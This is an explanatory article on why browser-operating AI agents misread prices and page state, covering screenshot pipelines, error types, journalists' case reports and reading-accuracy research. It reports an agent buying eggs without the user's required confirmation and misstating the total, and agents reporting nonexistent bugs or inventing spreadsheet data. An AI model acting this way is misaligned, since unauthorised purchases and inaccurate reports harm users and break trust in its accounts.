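# How browser-operating AI agents misread web pages

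## How does a browser agent read a web page?

A browser agent is an AI system that operates a web browser to carry out tasks such as filling in forms, comparing prices or booking a flight. It observes a page, chooses an action such as a click, and observes again. The agent usually reads the page with a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text. Ordinary software called a harness supplies the model's observations, carries out its actions and may impose a procedure, such as stopping for human approval before a payment.

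An agent misreads a page when its account of the page differs from what the page shows or means. The term covers faults that have little in common, such as a fee that never reached the model, one digit mistaken for another, or a discount mistaken for a price. Telling them apart requires some knowledge of what happens between the page and the model's answer.

### The observe-and-act loop

Shi, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces*, give the loop a compact formal description. The user sets a goal G. At step t the website is in some state s(t). The agent receives an observation o(t) and picks an action a(t), and the action moves the website to its next state:

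s(t+1) = T(s(t), a(t))

T stands for how the website responds. The notation is useful because it separates the state, s, from the observation, o. The state includes the full length of the page, every ticked box and the contents of the cart. The agent sees only the observation, which is a screenshot or outline of part of that state.

A turn begins when the harness takes a screenshot of the viewport, the part of the page currently visible in the browser window. A long checkout page may fill three or four viewports, but the screenshot shows only one.

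The harness then shrinks the picture if it is larger than the model accepts. The smaller picture loses detail, and its coordinates no longer match the real screen, so the harness has to convert the position of every click. In Google's *Computer use*, the developer guide for its Gemini models, the model gives positions on a 1000 by 1000 grid whatever the shape of the window. In a window of 1440 by 900 pixels, a click at (450, 120) on that grid lands on the pixel (648, 108). Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) lists a fault in which the harness gets the conversion wrong and every click misses in the same direction. This can look as if the model misread the picture, even though it may have located the button correctly.

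Most vision-language models then cut the screenshot into a grid of small patches and turn each patch into a list of numbers, which the model processes along with the words of the request. Models process both text and images in units called tokens, and one screenshot takes up roughly 1,000 to 1,800 tokens, according to Anthropic's *Computer use tool*. Usually no separate program transcribes the text in the image first, so the model has to work out the characters in a price, for example, from a pattern of light and dark.

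The model now produces some reasoning and an action in a fixed format, such as clicking, typing or scrolling. Google's Gemini 3 models attach a short statement of intent to each action, such as "Click the search box to type the destination." The harness performs the action, waits for the page to respond, captures the viewport again and sends the new screenshot to the model. The loop ends when the model answers without another action, or when the harness reaches a step limit.

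The model does not have to look at the page between actions. Anthropic's and OpenAI's current tools both let it return several actions at once, such as a click on a search field followed by the text to type there. The model then chooses the second action based on what it predicts the first will do.

### Three kinds of input

A screenshot alone gives the model roughly what a person sees, including layout, colour, product photographs, a struck-through old price or a greyed-out button. It works on anything that a screen can display, but it omits whatever lies outside the viewport and facts that have no visible form, such as where a link leads. Shi and colleagues set a trap in their test shop by changing a link's destination. The change appears in the page's underlying text but not in the screenshot.

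Some harnesses draw a small numbered box on the screenshot over each element that the agent can operate. Researchers call this set-of-mark prompting. The model can then answer "click 7" instead of estimating a position. The marks help the model click the right element but do little to help it read the page, since plain text such as a fee usually gets no mark, and on a crowded page the marks can cover nearby small print.

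The third arrangement adds the accessibility tree, a text outline of the page's elements that the browser makes for screen readers. Where a screenshot shows a small square with a tick in it, the tree may have a line of text giving the element's role (checkbox), label and state (checked). Prices appear as text, so the agent doesn't have to read them from an image. The tree can also include elements outside the visible part of the page.

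Anthropic's *Browser use tool* describes a page-reading function whose output depends on which of three settings the agent chooses. The default returns every visible element. A second setting returns only interactive elements, which shortens the output but would omit a handling fee printed as plain text. Only the third includes elements outside the viewport. The specification caps the output at 50,000 characters for all three settings, and the agent has to narrow its request if a page exceeds that limit.

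The tree also has gaps. Anthropic lists interfaces drawn as a single image, long lists that load in pieces, and frames from another website (payment forms are often in such frames). Carelessly built pages create more gaps. web.dev's *Build agent-friendly websites*, a Google guide for site owners, gives the example of a generic page element that styling and scripts have turned into a working button, though nothing in the page's structure identifies it as one. The tree can also lose meaning conveyed by the layout. Three prices in a row, "$100 $80 $20", may not show that the first is crossed out and the last is a saving.

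### What the main products use

The large developers now offer more than one kind of input. Anthropic has two tools, both in versions dated August 2026. Its computer use tool relies only on screenshots and positions. Its browser use tool, which the company recommends for tasks that stay inside web pages, combines the accessibility tree with screenshots. Each element in the tree has a tag such as "ref_2" that the model can use to specify what to click, so the screenshot doesn't need numbered marks. Anthropic advises reading the tree before taking a screenshot, partly because the tree often uses fewer tokens. An agent that follows this advice may complete a task on a simple page without taking a screenshot.

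OpenAI's developer guide makes a similar split between a toolset that uses screenshots with mouse and keyboard actions and one that reads page text and operates controls. For its GPT-6 Astra model, the company recommends another method, in which the model writes a short program to operate the browser and receives whatever text or images the program returns. The model then chooses what to look at, and it can miss something by not requesting it. Google's tool takes screenshots.

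Finished consumer products have also mixed their inputs. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) describes an agent that could choose between a visual browser and a text-based one. According to an older copy of OpenAI's *Publishers and developers FAQ*, the company's Atlas browser, since retired, used the labels that site builders add for screen readers to help interpret pages. Two shopping assistants built on the same model can therefore receive quite different versions of the same page, so knowing which model an agent used reveals little about what input it had when it made a mistake.

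### Five kinds of failure

Suppose a user tells a browser agent to buy the desk lamp with standard delivery and no extras, but only if the total is $95 or less. The agent reaches the following invented checkout page.

| Part of the page | Contents |
|---|---|
| Top of the window | Desk lamp, $80. Old price of $100, struck through. "You save $20" |
| Middle of the window | Standard delivery, $5, selected. "Protection plan, $10", with its box already ticked |
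| Below the edge of the window | Order summary: lamp $80, plan $10, delivery $5, handling fee $5. Total $100 |
| Strip that stays in view at the bottom | "Place order" button |

The all-in total is $100. This is everything the buyer will pay for the chosen item, including taxes, mandatory fees and delivery. The agent should untick the plan, see the total fall to $90, and order. The page makes this harder by showing a low price first and adding a required fee later, which is called drip pricing, and by ticking the plan in advance. The pre-ticked plan is a dark pattern, an interface design that leads users to choices they would not otherwise make.

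Amazon AGI Lab's *What makes browser use hard for AI Agents?* divides the agent's work on a page into perception, which is finding the right element, and actuation, which is operating it. That division suits an engineer diagnosing failed clicks, but a finer one is more useful for understanding misreadings. The finer division below is a working scheme, not a standard in the field.

A coverage error occurs when the information the model needs never reaches it. The agent unticks the plan, adds $80 and $5, reports a total of $85 and presses the button. The buyer pays $90 because the agent missed the handling fee, which was below the edge of the window. Missing information may also be under a pop-up, on a later page, or in a part of the page that has not loaded yet. Some coverage errors are easy to mistake for poor reasoning. Anthropic notes that the operating system draws certain dropdown menus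 outside the captured area, so an agent can struggle to use a menu that appears in none of its screenshots.

In a recognition error, the information is in the image, but the model mistakes characters or symbols for others or misses one. Here the agent scrolls down but reads the $100 total as $10, concludes that it is well under the limit, and places the order with the plan included.

In an interpretation error, the model reads the characters correctly but mistakes their meaning. For example, it reads "You save $20" and reports that the lamp costs $20. A check that only searches the page for "$20" will miss this error because the figure is there.

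State errors are mistakes about the condition of the interface, such as which option is selected or whether an action took effect. An agent that needs to clear a ticked box may misread it as empty and leave it alone. Or it may try to click the box, miss by a few pixels, and continue as though it had cleared it.

The last kind is the checking failure, in which the agent never compares the page with the request. Suppose the agent has scrolled, read every figure correctly and understood what each one means. Its notes include the page's $100 total and protection plan, as well as the request's $95 limit and instruction to buy no extras, but it still places the order.

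A buyer who finds a charge of $100 on a receipt cannot tell whether the agent misread the total, thought the box was unticked or skipped the comparison. A log of the screenshots and the model's reasoning can often identify the error, which matters because the remedies differ. A sharper image may fix a dropped digit, but it won't reveal a fee below the edge of the window, for which the agent has to scroll. Coverage and recognition errors are failures to see what is on the page, while interpretation errors are failures to understand it. State errors can be of either type, since the agent may overlook a faint tick or wrongly assume that a click worked. Errors can also combine. If the agent's click misses the box and the next screenshot plainly shows the tick still there, the agent's false belief that the box is unticked is a state error, and its failure to compare that belief with the new screenshot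 is a checking failure.

### Why one wrong reading spreads

The simplest reason long tasks fail, given by Amazon AGI Lab, is that each step succeeds only some of the time, and the probabilities multiply. For example, if an agent got each step right 98% of the time and its errors were independent, it would complete 20 steps without an error about 67% of the time.

Misreadings are worse than that sum suggests, because later steps rely on them. Suppose the user had asked for the cheapest lamp from three shops. The agent wrongly notes $20 for the lamp above, then finds others at $70 and $75. It reads both of those prices correctly and compares the three figures correctly, but returns to buy the first lamp because of the earlier error.

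The agent's own notes help preserve the false figure. The model's earlier text normally stays in its input from turn to turn, but the harness may discard old screenshots because they are bulky. For models that can handle it, Anthropic suggests keeping the last three screenshots and pruning every 25 turns; for its newest models, it advises against removing screenshots this way. If the screenshot is removed and the text stays, the model's input still includes "the lamp costs $20" but not the image it could have used to correct the error.

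An agent's actions also change the evidence available to it. Pressing "Continue" loads another page, which may not show the struck-through price or the ticked box. The harness is little help because it reports only whether an action was carried out. After a click it can return only "OK", which confirms that the click took place but not that it hit the intended box. When the model sends several actions together, the harness stops at the first one that fails. A click that lands harmlessly beside the box doesn't count as a failure, so the remaining actions still run.

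Each new observation gives the agent another chance to notice a mistake. If the agent believes the lamp costs $20 and then sees an order total of $100, the contradiction is obvious, and it loses only time by going back to check. That chance lasts until the order goes through. The next screenshot shows a confirmation page, which may list the protection plan as one line among several, but the shop has already charged the card.

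## What have agents been seen to misread?

Most published accounts of misreadings come from journalists who gave an agent an errand and then checked its work. The best-known cases involve Operator, a browser agent that worked from screenshots. OpenAI released it as a preview in January 2025 and has since replaced it.

### The $13 internet plan

Technology columnist Geoffrey Fowler describes asking Operator to look for a cheaper plan in his account with Comcast, an American internet provider, in The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life* (2025). The agent paused for him to log in, and about two minutes later it reported a plan for $13 a month.

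Fowler was paying $68, and $13 seemed far too low, so he looked at the agent's browser window. Comcast's page listed the plan at "-$13", meaning $13 a month less than his current one. When he then asked the agent for the full price, including taxes and fees, it gave the right total. It also found a $16 rise after an introductory period in the fine print, which Fowler thought made the offer a bad deal.

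The article doesn't give the total, but its other figures are enough for a rough estimate. This estimate excludes taxes and assumes that the $16 is added to the introductory price.

| Version of the offer | Monthly price | Against the $68 bill |
|---|---|---|
| As the agent first reported it | $13 | $55 less |
| As Comcast meant it | $68 − $13 = $55 | $13 less |
| After the introductory period | $55 + $16 = $71 | $3 more |

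To arrive at a price of $13 a month, the agent had to miss the minus sign, which is a recognition error, and also mistake a price difference for a price, which is an interpretation error. Fowler attributed the mistake to the missed sign, but with that error alone the agent would have concluded that the plan cost $13 more than the current one, or $81, and kept looking. If it had seen the sign but still taken the figure for a price, it would have found a plan that paid the customer $13 a month, which is absurd enough to prompt a second look.

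OpenAI told Fowler that it was working on the AI's "perception". Better perception might have kept the model from missing the minus sign, but it would not have corrected the interpretation error. The model may also have detected the mark and treated it as a dash, like the ones that introduce items in a list, in which case both errors were errors of interpretation. The article doesn't include a log that could show which happened.

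Operator found the fine print and worked out the total for its second answer, so the information was available when it gave the first. Either it hadn't looked for the terms or it had seen them and left them out. The follow-up question may have made the difference, but this is one columnist's experience, and it would take controlled tests to show whether asking for the total works in general.

### The $31 eggs

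The same article in The Washington Post describes a more expensive failure. Fowler asked Operator to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered" and logged it into grocery services that had his card details. The agent found eggs for $5.99 on a site called Mercato and correctly noticed that the site had a $20 minimum order. It then switched to Instacart, another delivery service, and Fowler walked away from his computer. A few minutes later his credit card app alerted him to a purchase. He later pieced together the bill:

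| Charge | Amount |
|---|---|
| A dozen large white eggs | $13.19 |
| Delivery fee | $7.99 |
| Service fees | $4.00 |
| Tip | $3.00 |
| Priority fee | $3.00 |
| Bag fee | $0.25 |
| Total | $31.43 |

Operator reported a total of $19.68, which is $11.75 too low. Fowler suspects that Instacart's checkout screen obscured some of the fees, which would be a coverage error. That is a reasonable guess, but missed charges alone can't explain the total, because no combination of the six amounts adds up to $19.68. Only the eggs, the delivery fee and the bag fee include cents, and no combination of them ends in 68.

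Hidden fees may still be part of the explanation, but something else must also have happened. The screen may have shown an earlier estimate with different amounts, or the model may have misread a digit, added badly, or even made the figure up.

The incident became known for the purchase rather than the wrong total. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, describes it in *Incident 1028* as a purchase without the user's consent. Fowler had asked the agent only to find eggs. OpenAI's rules required Operator to get confirmation before any purchase, and the company acknowledged that it had fallen short of its safeguards.

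Buying the eggs without permission was a separate failure from misreading the price. Operator would still have made the purchase without permission if it had correctly reported the price as $31.43. If it had asked first but quoted $19.68, Fowler would have been asked to approve the wrong price. Any purchase confirmation has this weakness if the agent supplies the figures.

An agent can also run up a large bill without misreading anything. CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?* retells a New York Times story about a startup founder who told an agent to get him a speaking slot at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The agent got one for $30,000, which he couldn't afford. Nothing in the account suggests that the agent misread the fee. The founder of the company that makes the agent told CBS that such problems can arise when a user's instructions conflict.

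### Bananas, DNA and track meets

In June 2025, the technology writer Timothy B. Lee gave Operator a picture of a grocery list with tick marks beside the 16 items he wanted (*Computer-use agents seem like a dead end*, 2025). Operator included five unticked items, left out Cheerios, and read the "(5)" after bananas as "15". OpenAI had by then moved Operator from GPT-4o to the newer o3, so Lee was testing a different version from the one Fowler used.

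The banana mistake looks like a plain recognition error, since an opening bracket resembles a 1. It is much harder to notice than a $13 internet plan, because a household might well want 15 bananas. Lee caught it because he knew what was on his own list. Stories like these show that an error can occur, but they are a skewed sample that over-represents absurd errors and those the user could easily check. If an agent gets a delivery fee wrong by a dollar, the user may never find out.

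Lee had Operator correct the list and then fill a shopping cart at a local supermarket's website. It added 13 of the 16 items and left out pineapple, onions and pasta sauce. Because the list was now correct, the error was a failure to check the cart against it, not a misreading of the picture. On a second attempt, the site logged Operator out partway through, and Operator began wrongly reporting that some items were not available for delivery. Filling the cart that time took more than 30 minutes and several interventions, while Lee ordered the same items himself in less than four minutes.

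A month later Lee (2025), in *ChatGPT Agent*, gave the same picture to Operator's successor. It transcribed 15 of the 16 items, missing only the onions, and put all 15 in the cart after Lee helped it past a login problem. The model may have become better at reading images, or it may have been lucky, since Lee reports only one run. The new agent's text-based browser can't explain the better transcription, because Lee supplied the list as an image rather than a web page.

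OpenAI found character errors in its own tests before it released Operator. In one test described in the *Operator System Card* (2025), the agent had to find a particular Ebola genome in a public database and report its first 60 letters. It reached the right page in all ten attempts but never gave the right letters. OpenAI blamed errors in reading or counting characters. The agent had similar trouble with Bitcoin addresses and with API keys, the long passwords that programs use to reach online services. It almost always read these off the screen when it could have copied and pasted them.

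Long random strings are much harder to report correctly than prices. An agent that got each character right 95% of the time, with independent errors, would report a 60-character string correctly only about 5% of the time, but a five-character price about 77% of the time. An agent that scored zero out of ten on a genome could therefore do much better on prices, though 77% would be a poor record for a shopping assistant.

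OpenAI also ran Operator, without its safeguards, on 100 prompts that resembled everyday use, such as making purchases and managing email. The testers found 13 errors that caused at least some nuisance, including a medication reminder with the wrong date and a wrong item in a food order. The journalists' stories don't provide a comparable error rate. Fowler, for example, mentions several tasks that went well, among them a restaurant booking and a change to a privacy setting, but he chose his tasks for an article. OpenAI's figure covers mistakes of every kind, though, and the company doesn't say how many of the 13 began with a misreading.

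An agent's wrong answer may have little to do with how it read the page, even when the tester knows the right answer. TidBITS's *Can Agentic Web Browsers Count?* tested whether several browsers with built-in AI could count the runners aged 18 or under on the online registration lists for three track meets. The correct answers were 197, 221 and 173. OpenAI's Atlas, then newly released, came close with 198, 223 and 173.

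Atlas got all three counts right on a second attempt, when it was also asked to put the runners into a spreadsheet. But for the third meet, the spreadsheet contained many invented names and ages. The article's author suspects that there was too much data for the model to keep in its input. Microsoft's Copilot, in the Edge browser, got its totals wrong because, according to its displayed reasoning, it estimated them from an assumed percentage of minors instead of counting the runners. Someone who saw only the totals could easily have concluded that Copilot had misread the ages.

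Perplexity's Comet browser reported 340 minors at a meet with 260 athletes. Comparing the two numbers would have exposed the error. Comet was in a research mode that doesn't operate web pages, so this wasn't strictly a browser agent's mistake.

Some agents mistake their own mouse errors for bugs in the page. The AI Village is a long-running public experiment in which AI models use computers to pursue open-ended goals, one of which involved playing online games. According to AI Village's *Claude Plays... Whatever it Wants*, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro tried more than 19 games and quickly gave up on most. It would try to drag a block with the mouse pointer in the wrong place, then conclude that the game was broken.

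In this state error, Gemini noticed that something had gone wrong but misidentified the cause. The more familiar state error is to assume that a missed click has worked. AI Digest's *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro* recounts that the same model once led other agents in a week of debugging that "documented" 26 bugs. The project's director told them that the problems were mainly user error. On a shopping site, an agent that makes this mistake might report that a discount code doesn't work when it has missed the "Apply" button.

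### Reports from 2026

More recent first-hand tests found different problems. For Reuters' *Can an AI shopping assistant make Santa's job easier?* (2026), reporters gave Meta's Muse agent $200 that November to buy presents for five fictional relatives. Muse bought five items within the budget, and the article mentions no misread price. Muse mainly had trouble completing purchases, hitting a dead end 11 times. Several retailers blocked outside agents or did not support purchases through them.

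Muse's five purchases don't show that agents have stopped misreading prices. Muse makes some purchases through connectors, software links that partner retailers build for agents, so it may not have needed to read those prices from a page. Five purchases are also too few to show much, since an agent that misread one order in five would still complete five orders without a mistake about a third of the time.

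A flight search in AFAR's *The Right and Wrong Way to Use AI Agents* looks more like a misreading at first. The writer asked Google's Gemini agent for a nonstop flight from the Washington area to Cancún on specific dates, and set rules about bags. After 21 minutes of clicking through Google Flights, the agent returned a $767 fare. Google's AI Mode, a conversational search that leaves the booking to the user, found a flight for $138 less in under ten seconds. Muse found the same lower fare in three minutes.

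The agent may have missed a cheaper flight further down the page, set a filter wrongly or stopped looking too soon. AFAR doesn't establish which, or whether the agent made a mistake at all. Muse described one of its money-saving options as having a tight layover, although the writer had asked for a nonstop flight. If that was the cheaper fare, then of the three tools, only the slow agent had followed the request.

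## Why do models get signs, digits and small text wrong?

The missed minus sign in the Comcast case and the bracket that became a 1 in Timothy Lee's grocery list were both small marks beside digits. Errors like these can arise in several ways. Software may shrink the screenshot until little of the mark remains. The model may write likely text in place of what is on the page, or leave out a sign that it has detected. It may also read every character correctly but get the meaning wrong.

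### Detail lost in shrinking

Anthropic publishes image-size limits for some of its models. As of May 2026, the Claude 4.6 family accepts images up to 1,568 pixels on the longer side and 1.15 million pixels in total, and Opus 4.7 accepts up to 2,576 pixels on the longer side and 3.75 million in total. Newer models may have different limits. If the harness sends an image over the limit, Anthropic's service shrinks it without warning.

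Suppose a screenshot is w pixels wide and h pixels high, with w the longer side. If L is the limit for the longer side and P the limit for the total, the service multiplies both dimensions by:

scale = min(1, L/w, √(P/(w × h)))

The table applies this to two common screens, 1080p (1920 by 1080 pixels) and 4K (3840 by 2160). The values are calculated from assumed text sizes, not measured. The minus sign is 7 pixels wide and 1 to 2 pixels thick, beside digits 12 pixels tall, which is roughly what a browser draws for ordinary body text.

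| Screen | Model | Scale | Minus sign after shrinking (pixels) | Digit height (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1080p | Claude 4.6 family | 0.74 | 5.2 wide, 0.7–1.5 thick | 8.9 |
| 4K | Claude 4.6 family | 0.37 | 2.6 wide, 0.4–0.7 thick | 4.5 |
| 1080p | Opus 4.7 | 1 | 7 wide, 1–2 thick | 12 |
| 4K | Opus 4.7 | 0.67 | 4.7 wide, 0.7–1.3 thick | 8.0 |

A pixel holds only one colour, so a line 0.4 pixels thick blends with its background. When a white 4K page is shrunk by simple averaging, a black line one pixel thick becomes pale grey, at most 37% as dark as before. If the line falls across two rows of pixels, each row gets only part of that darkness. Small print is often grey already, which makes its lines even fainter. A decimal point two pixels square would cover about 55% of a single pixel. Digits in the smallest legible pixel fonts are five rows tall, so at 4.5 rows a 3 and an 8 may differ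 by only a faint dot or two.

A 4K screen with a 4.6 model is close to a worst case. Many people set such a screen to draw everything at double size, which brings the minus sign back to the size it would be on a 1080p screen. An agent with its own virtual window can make that window small enough that its screenshots need no shrinking. Anthropic suggests starting at 1280 by 720 pixels for the 4.6 family. But if the harness shrinks a 4K screenshot to that size, a 16-pixel checkbox ends up about 5 pixels wide, by Anthropic's estimate, and the minus sign about 2.

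The model then cuts the picture into patches that are large compared with a minus sign. A 1280 by 720 image has 921,600 pixels. At Anthropic's 1,000 to 1,800 tokens per screenshot, each token covers about 500 to 900 pixels, or a square 23 to 30 pixels on a side. A full-size minus sign fills 1% to 3% of such a square. The text "-$13" is about 35 pixels wide at full size, so the sign may land in a different square from the digits.

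The model multiplies each patch's pixels by weights learned in training rather than simply averaging them, so a tiny mark can have a large effect if its weights are large enough. Later steps also combine information from neighbouring patches. But a patch with a minus sign has almost the same pixels as one without it. Training has to make the model respond to that difference but ignore many others of the same size, such as a slight change of font.

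Experiments suggest that models can cope with text being shrunk a fair amount. In *Reading, Not Thinking*, Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026) gave models pictures of school science questions at different sizes. Most models kept their accuracy down to half size, but it fell sharply below that. In *VISTA-Bench*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking scored 3.1 percentage points lower overall when questions were presented as pictures, and 7.7 percentage points lower when the pictures used 9-point type.

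Such tests probably understate the risk of misreading a sign. A model that can't make out one letter of "photosynthesis" can infer it from the others, but it can't tell from the digits "13" whether there was a minus sign in front of them.

### Likely text in place of visible text

The ability to fill in missing letters can also cause errors. A vision-language model learns from training which text is likely, and it may write that text even when the picture clearly shows something else.

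Lee, Ak and colleagues tested this in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026). They made 1,455 one-page documents in English, Chinese and Korean, then altered about 5% of the characters by scrambling letters within words, inserting random characters or substituting similar-looking ones. Every character remained legible. They then asked 15 systems to transcribe the pages. Two were traditional optical character recognition (OCR) programs, which identify characters with essentially no knowledge of which words are likely.

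On the English pages, the alterations raised the traditional programs' word error rate by at most 0.72 percentage points. InternVL3.5-4B, the worst of the general-purpose models, had an increase of up to 6.9 points. GPT-5.4-mini's rate rose by about 2 points with scrambled or similar-looking letters and 0.6 with random ones. Gemini 3 Flash was as steady as the traditional programs, its rate rising by no more than 0.23 points.

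Some errors were ordinary misreadings, but others restored the original word, as when a model writes "problem" for "prbolem". Restorations made up 24% of GPT-5.4-mini's errors on scrambled words, while Gemini 3 Flash and the traditional programs restored no words. GPT-5.4-mini got only 3.4% of the scrambled words wrong, so it corrected fewer than one in a hundred. Scrambling some words also raised its error rate on the unaltered words of the same page to 2.5%, compared with 0.7% on clean documents.

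Such corrections are also inconsistent. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026) reports that, in a test on historical Uruguayan documents, a Qwen 3.6 model corrected the misspelling "avejas" but preserved "permamentes". *When Semantics Mislead Vision* (2025) describes a related weakness in which models read meaningful words in photographs accurately but failed when meaningless strings replaced them.

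Lee and colleagues examined the internal workings of Qwen3-VL-4B, a small model, to find out whether a model overlooks the altered letters. They highlighted one word per document and asked the model to read it. The model read 20 of 409 scrambled words as the original word, but never did so when the word had been replaced with random letters. In some of its processing steps, it gave more weight to the image patches containing a word when that word was scrambled, so it hadn't simply skipped the change.

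Scrambling had made little difference to the model's internal representation of the restored words. Nineteen of the 20 came from the quarter of words whose representations stayed closest to the originals, and all 20 had seven letters or fewer. This evidence comes from one small model, and the researchers warn that others may work differently.

A model has weaker expectations about prices than about words. Almost any two digits make a plausible price, so a model has little reason to read 13 as 18. Expectation may affect the sign more, because shops display "$13" far more often than "-$13". A model that favours the usual form would tend to drop the minus sign, though Lee and colleagues didn't test this.

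Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, used a series of questions about photographs of landmarks, celebrities, insects and other subjects to separate failures of recognition from failures of knowledge. If a model gives the wrong country for a palace, the researchers ask whether the photograph shows that palace, by name, then repeat the question with three wrong names. If the model answers all four correctly, they count the palace as recognised. They then repeat the original question with the palace's name in it. A correct answer now means the model knew the fact but failed to retrieve it from the picture.

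Four open models, tested on two sets of photographs, failed to recognise the subject in 6% to 26% of cases. In 37% to 64% of cases they recognised it but didn't know the fact they were asked about, and in another 13% to 21% they answered correctly only when the question named the subject.

Identifying an insect has little in common with reading a minus sign, so these percentages don't show how well models read prices. But the same method could work for prices. A tester could ask the model whether there is a mark before the 13, then tell it in words that the page lists the plan at "minus $13" and ask what the customer would pay.

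### The same text as characters and as a picture

Another way to isolate reading errors is to give a model the same text as characters and as a picture. Liu and colleagues tested more than 30 models this way on 1,500 questions, most of them multiple choice. GPT-5.2 scored 69.5% with characters and 57.8% with pictures. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell only from 81.9% to 80.3%, so a large drop isn't inevitable.

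Liu and colleagues also had separate programs transcribe the pictures and gave the transcripts to the models. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 59.1% with the original characters, 52.3% with pictures and 56.0% with the best program's transcripts. Those transcripts recovered a little over half of the loss. The researchers conclude that difficulty reading the pictures is the main cause, although good transcripts don't close the whole gap.

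Sun and colleagues reached almost the opposite conclusion. They tested seven models, including the same Qwen3-VL-8B. It solved 93.6% of a set of school arithmetic problems when they were given as text, but only 30.7% when they were given as images. When it transcribed each image and then, in a separate step, solved the problem from its transcript, it scored 94.8%, so it could evidently read the problems.

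The main difference was the length of Qwen3-VL-8B's answers, which averaged 618 characters across the tests when the input was text and 32 when it was a picture. With pictures, the model skipped the working and went straight to an answer. Sun and colleagues also classified 4,195 errors from all seven models. Calculation errors made up 11.1% of the errors with text and 16.7% with pictures, while the shares due to faulty logic or missing knowledge hardly changed.

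A training experiment by Sun and colleagues gives stronger support. They trained the language part of Qwen3-VL-8B on the model's own worked solutions to text versions of similar problems, and left the image part unchanged. The model's score on problems shown as images rose from 30.7% to 92.7%, so the image part must already have been passing on nearly everything the model needed.

The two findings are easier to reconcile if the balance of causes depends on the task. Skipping the working greatly reduces accuracy on arithmetic problems but may matter less on multiple-choice questions about facts. The balance also depends on the model. GPT-5.2 did as well on arithmetic problems shown as images as on typed ones, but its accuracy on questions about Wikipedia passages fell from 97.5% to 71.7% when the entire input was an image.

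A browser agent that skips steps in its arithmetic could get a total wrong even after reading every price correctly. Reasoning before each action should help, but developers can limit it to save time and money. Anthropic advises medium rather than high reasoning effort for most uses of the 4.6 models because extra reasoning did little for tasks that mainly involve finding and clicking things. It may help more with adding up a bill.

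Sun and colleagues also found that a model's overall transcription error rate correlated only weakly (0.24) with how well it answered questions from pictures. They suggest that errors in a few critical characters may matter more than the total. For example, a model that transcribes a 600-word page perfectly except for the minus sign before one price has a word error rate of less than 0.2%.

### A sign lost between reading and writing

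A model may also hold information about a number's sign internally but fail to write the sign. In *Can LLMs subtract numbers?*, Jobanputra, Walter and colleagues (2025) found some evidence of this in a text-only test. They gave subtraction problems to eight pretrained language models, which had learned to predict text but had not yet been trained to follow instructions. Half of the problems had positive answers and half negative.

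Three of the models, Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-27B and Llama-3.1-70B, got nearly all the positive answers right but fewer than 5% of the negative ones. Often the digits were correct and only the minus sign was missing. OLMo-2-32B gave a fully correct negative answer only 13.7% of the time, but it got the digits right 96.6% of the time. The pattern was weaker in some of the other models until the prompt included five worked examples. All eight models then produced the right digits at least 87% of the time, though most still usually left out the sign.

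The researchers next trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a fact from a model's internal numbers. Using the final layer of three of the models, the probes predicted with at least 99% accuracy whether an answer should be negative. Information about the sign was therefore still present just before the models wrote their answers without the minus sign.

The same explanation may not apply to the Comcast error, because the model has to work out the sign in a subtraction problem but detect it on a web page. The probe result also doesn't establish that the model formed a negative answer and then dropped the sign. Both numbers appear in the problem, so the probe may only be detecting which is larger, and a probe can pick up information that the model doesn't use.

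The further training also removed most of the problem. Instruction-trained versions of the same eight models got 88% to 100% of the negative answers right, and these versions are closer to the models in browser agents. The study showed that a model can omit a sign even when its internal state contains the information needed to supply it. To show that this happens with screenshots, researchers would need to train a probe on pictures of prices with and without minus signs, then look for cases where the probe detects the sign but the model's answer lacks it.

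### Correct characters, wrong meaning

Even a perfect transcript can lead to the wrong price, partly because websites have many ways to show a negative amount or a reduction.

| On the page | Usual meaning | Possible interpretation error |
|---|---|---|
| -$13, with a hyphen | $13 less, or a credit | A dash that introduces a price of $13 |
| −$13, with a true minus sign | The same | The same |
| ($13) | A negative amount, in accounts | A price mentioned in passing |
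| $13 in red | A negative balance, or a sale price | Whichever of the two doesn't apply |
| "Save $13" or "$13 off" | The size of a reduction | The price after the reduction |
| ~~$100~~ | An old price | The current price |
| $13 CR | A credit | A charge |

A hyphen and a true minus sign look much alike but are different characters to a computer. Some sites use a third character, the en dash, as a minus sign. A program that checks an agent's figures by searching the page for a hyphen would therefore miss many negative amounts. The hyphen is also the most ambiguous of the three, since it can mark a range ("$13-$15").

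A colour's meaning depends on the setting. Red often means a loss in Western accounts, while stock tables in China and Japan use it for a rise. A model can misread a crossed-out price in two ways. The line may be only a pixel or two thick, so shrinking the image can erase it, just as it can erase a minus sign, which is a recognition error. Or the model may detect the line but still take the old price for the current one, which is an interpretation error.

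Even a reader who sees the minus sign in "-$13" has to know what the $13 is subtracted from. On Comcast's page, it was subtracted from the customer's current bill. On a page for customising a laptop, it might be subtracted from the price of the standard model, and on a bank statement it would usually be money leaving the account. This information may be in a heading far from the figure, or it may be missing because the site's designers assumed the customer would know it.

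Decimal points and currency signs can be just as ambiguous. On a German site, "1.299 €" means €1,299, but an American reader might take it for about €1.30. A "$" on a Canadian site normally means Canadian dollars. An agent that copies such prices exactly may still report the wrong amount.

Some evidence suggests that models that read text well can still draw the wrong conclusions from it. *Reasoning-OCR* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) contains 150 questions that require several steps of reasoning about text in images such as charts, labels and documents. InternVL2.5-8B scored 47.8% on these questions, compared with 93.0% on an established test of simpler questions about documents. GPT-4o, the basis of the first version of Operator, scored 68.1% on them when it reasoned step by step and 49.3% when it didn't.

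Those models are now old, and their wrong answers include errors in logic and arithmetic as well as interpretation. Newer models still struggle with information that has to be inferred from a picture. *GSM8K-V* (Yuan, Yan and colleagues, 2025) turned arithmetic problems into series of illustrated scenes. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, solved 59% of them, compared with 91% for people.

### Tests of signs and decimal points

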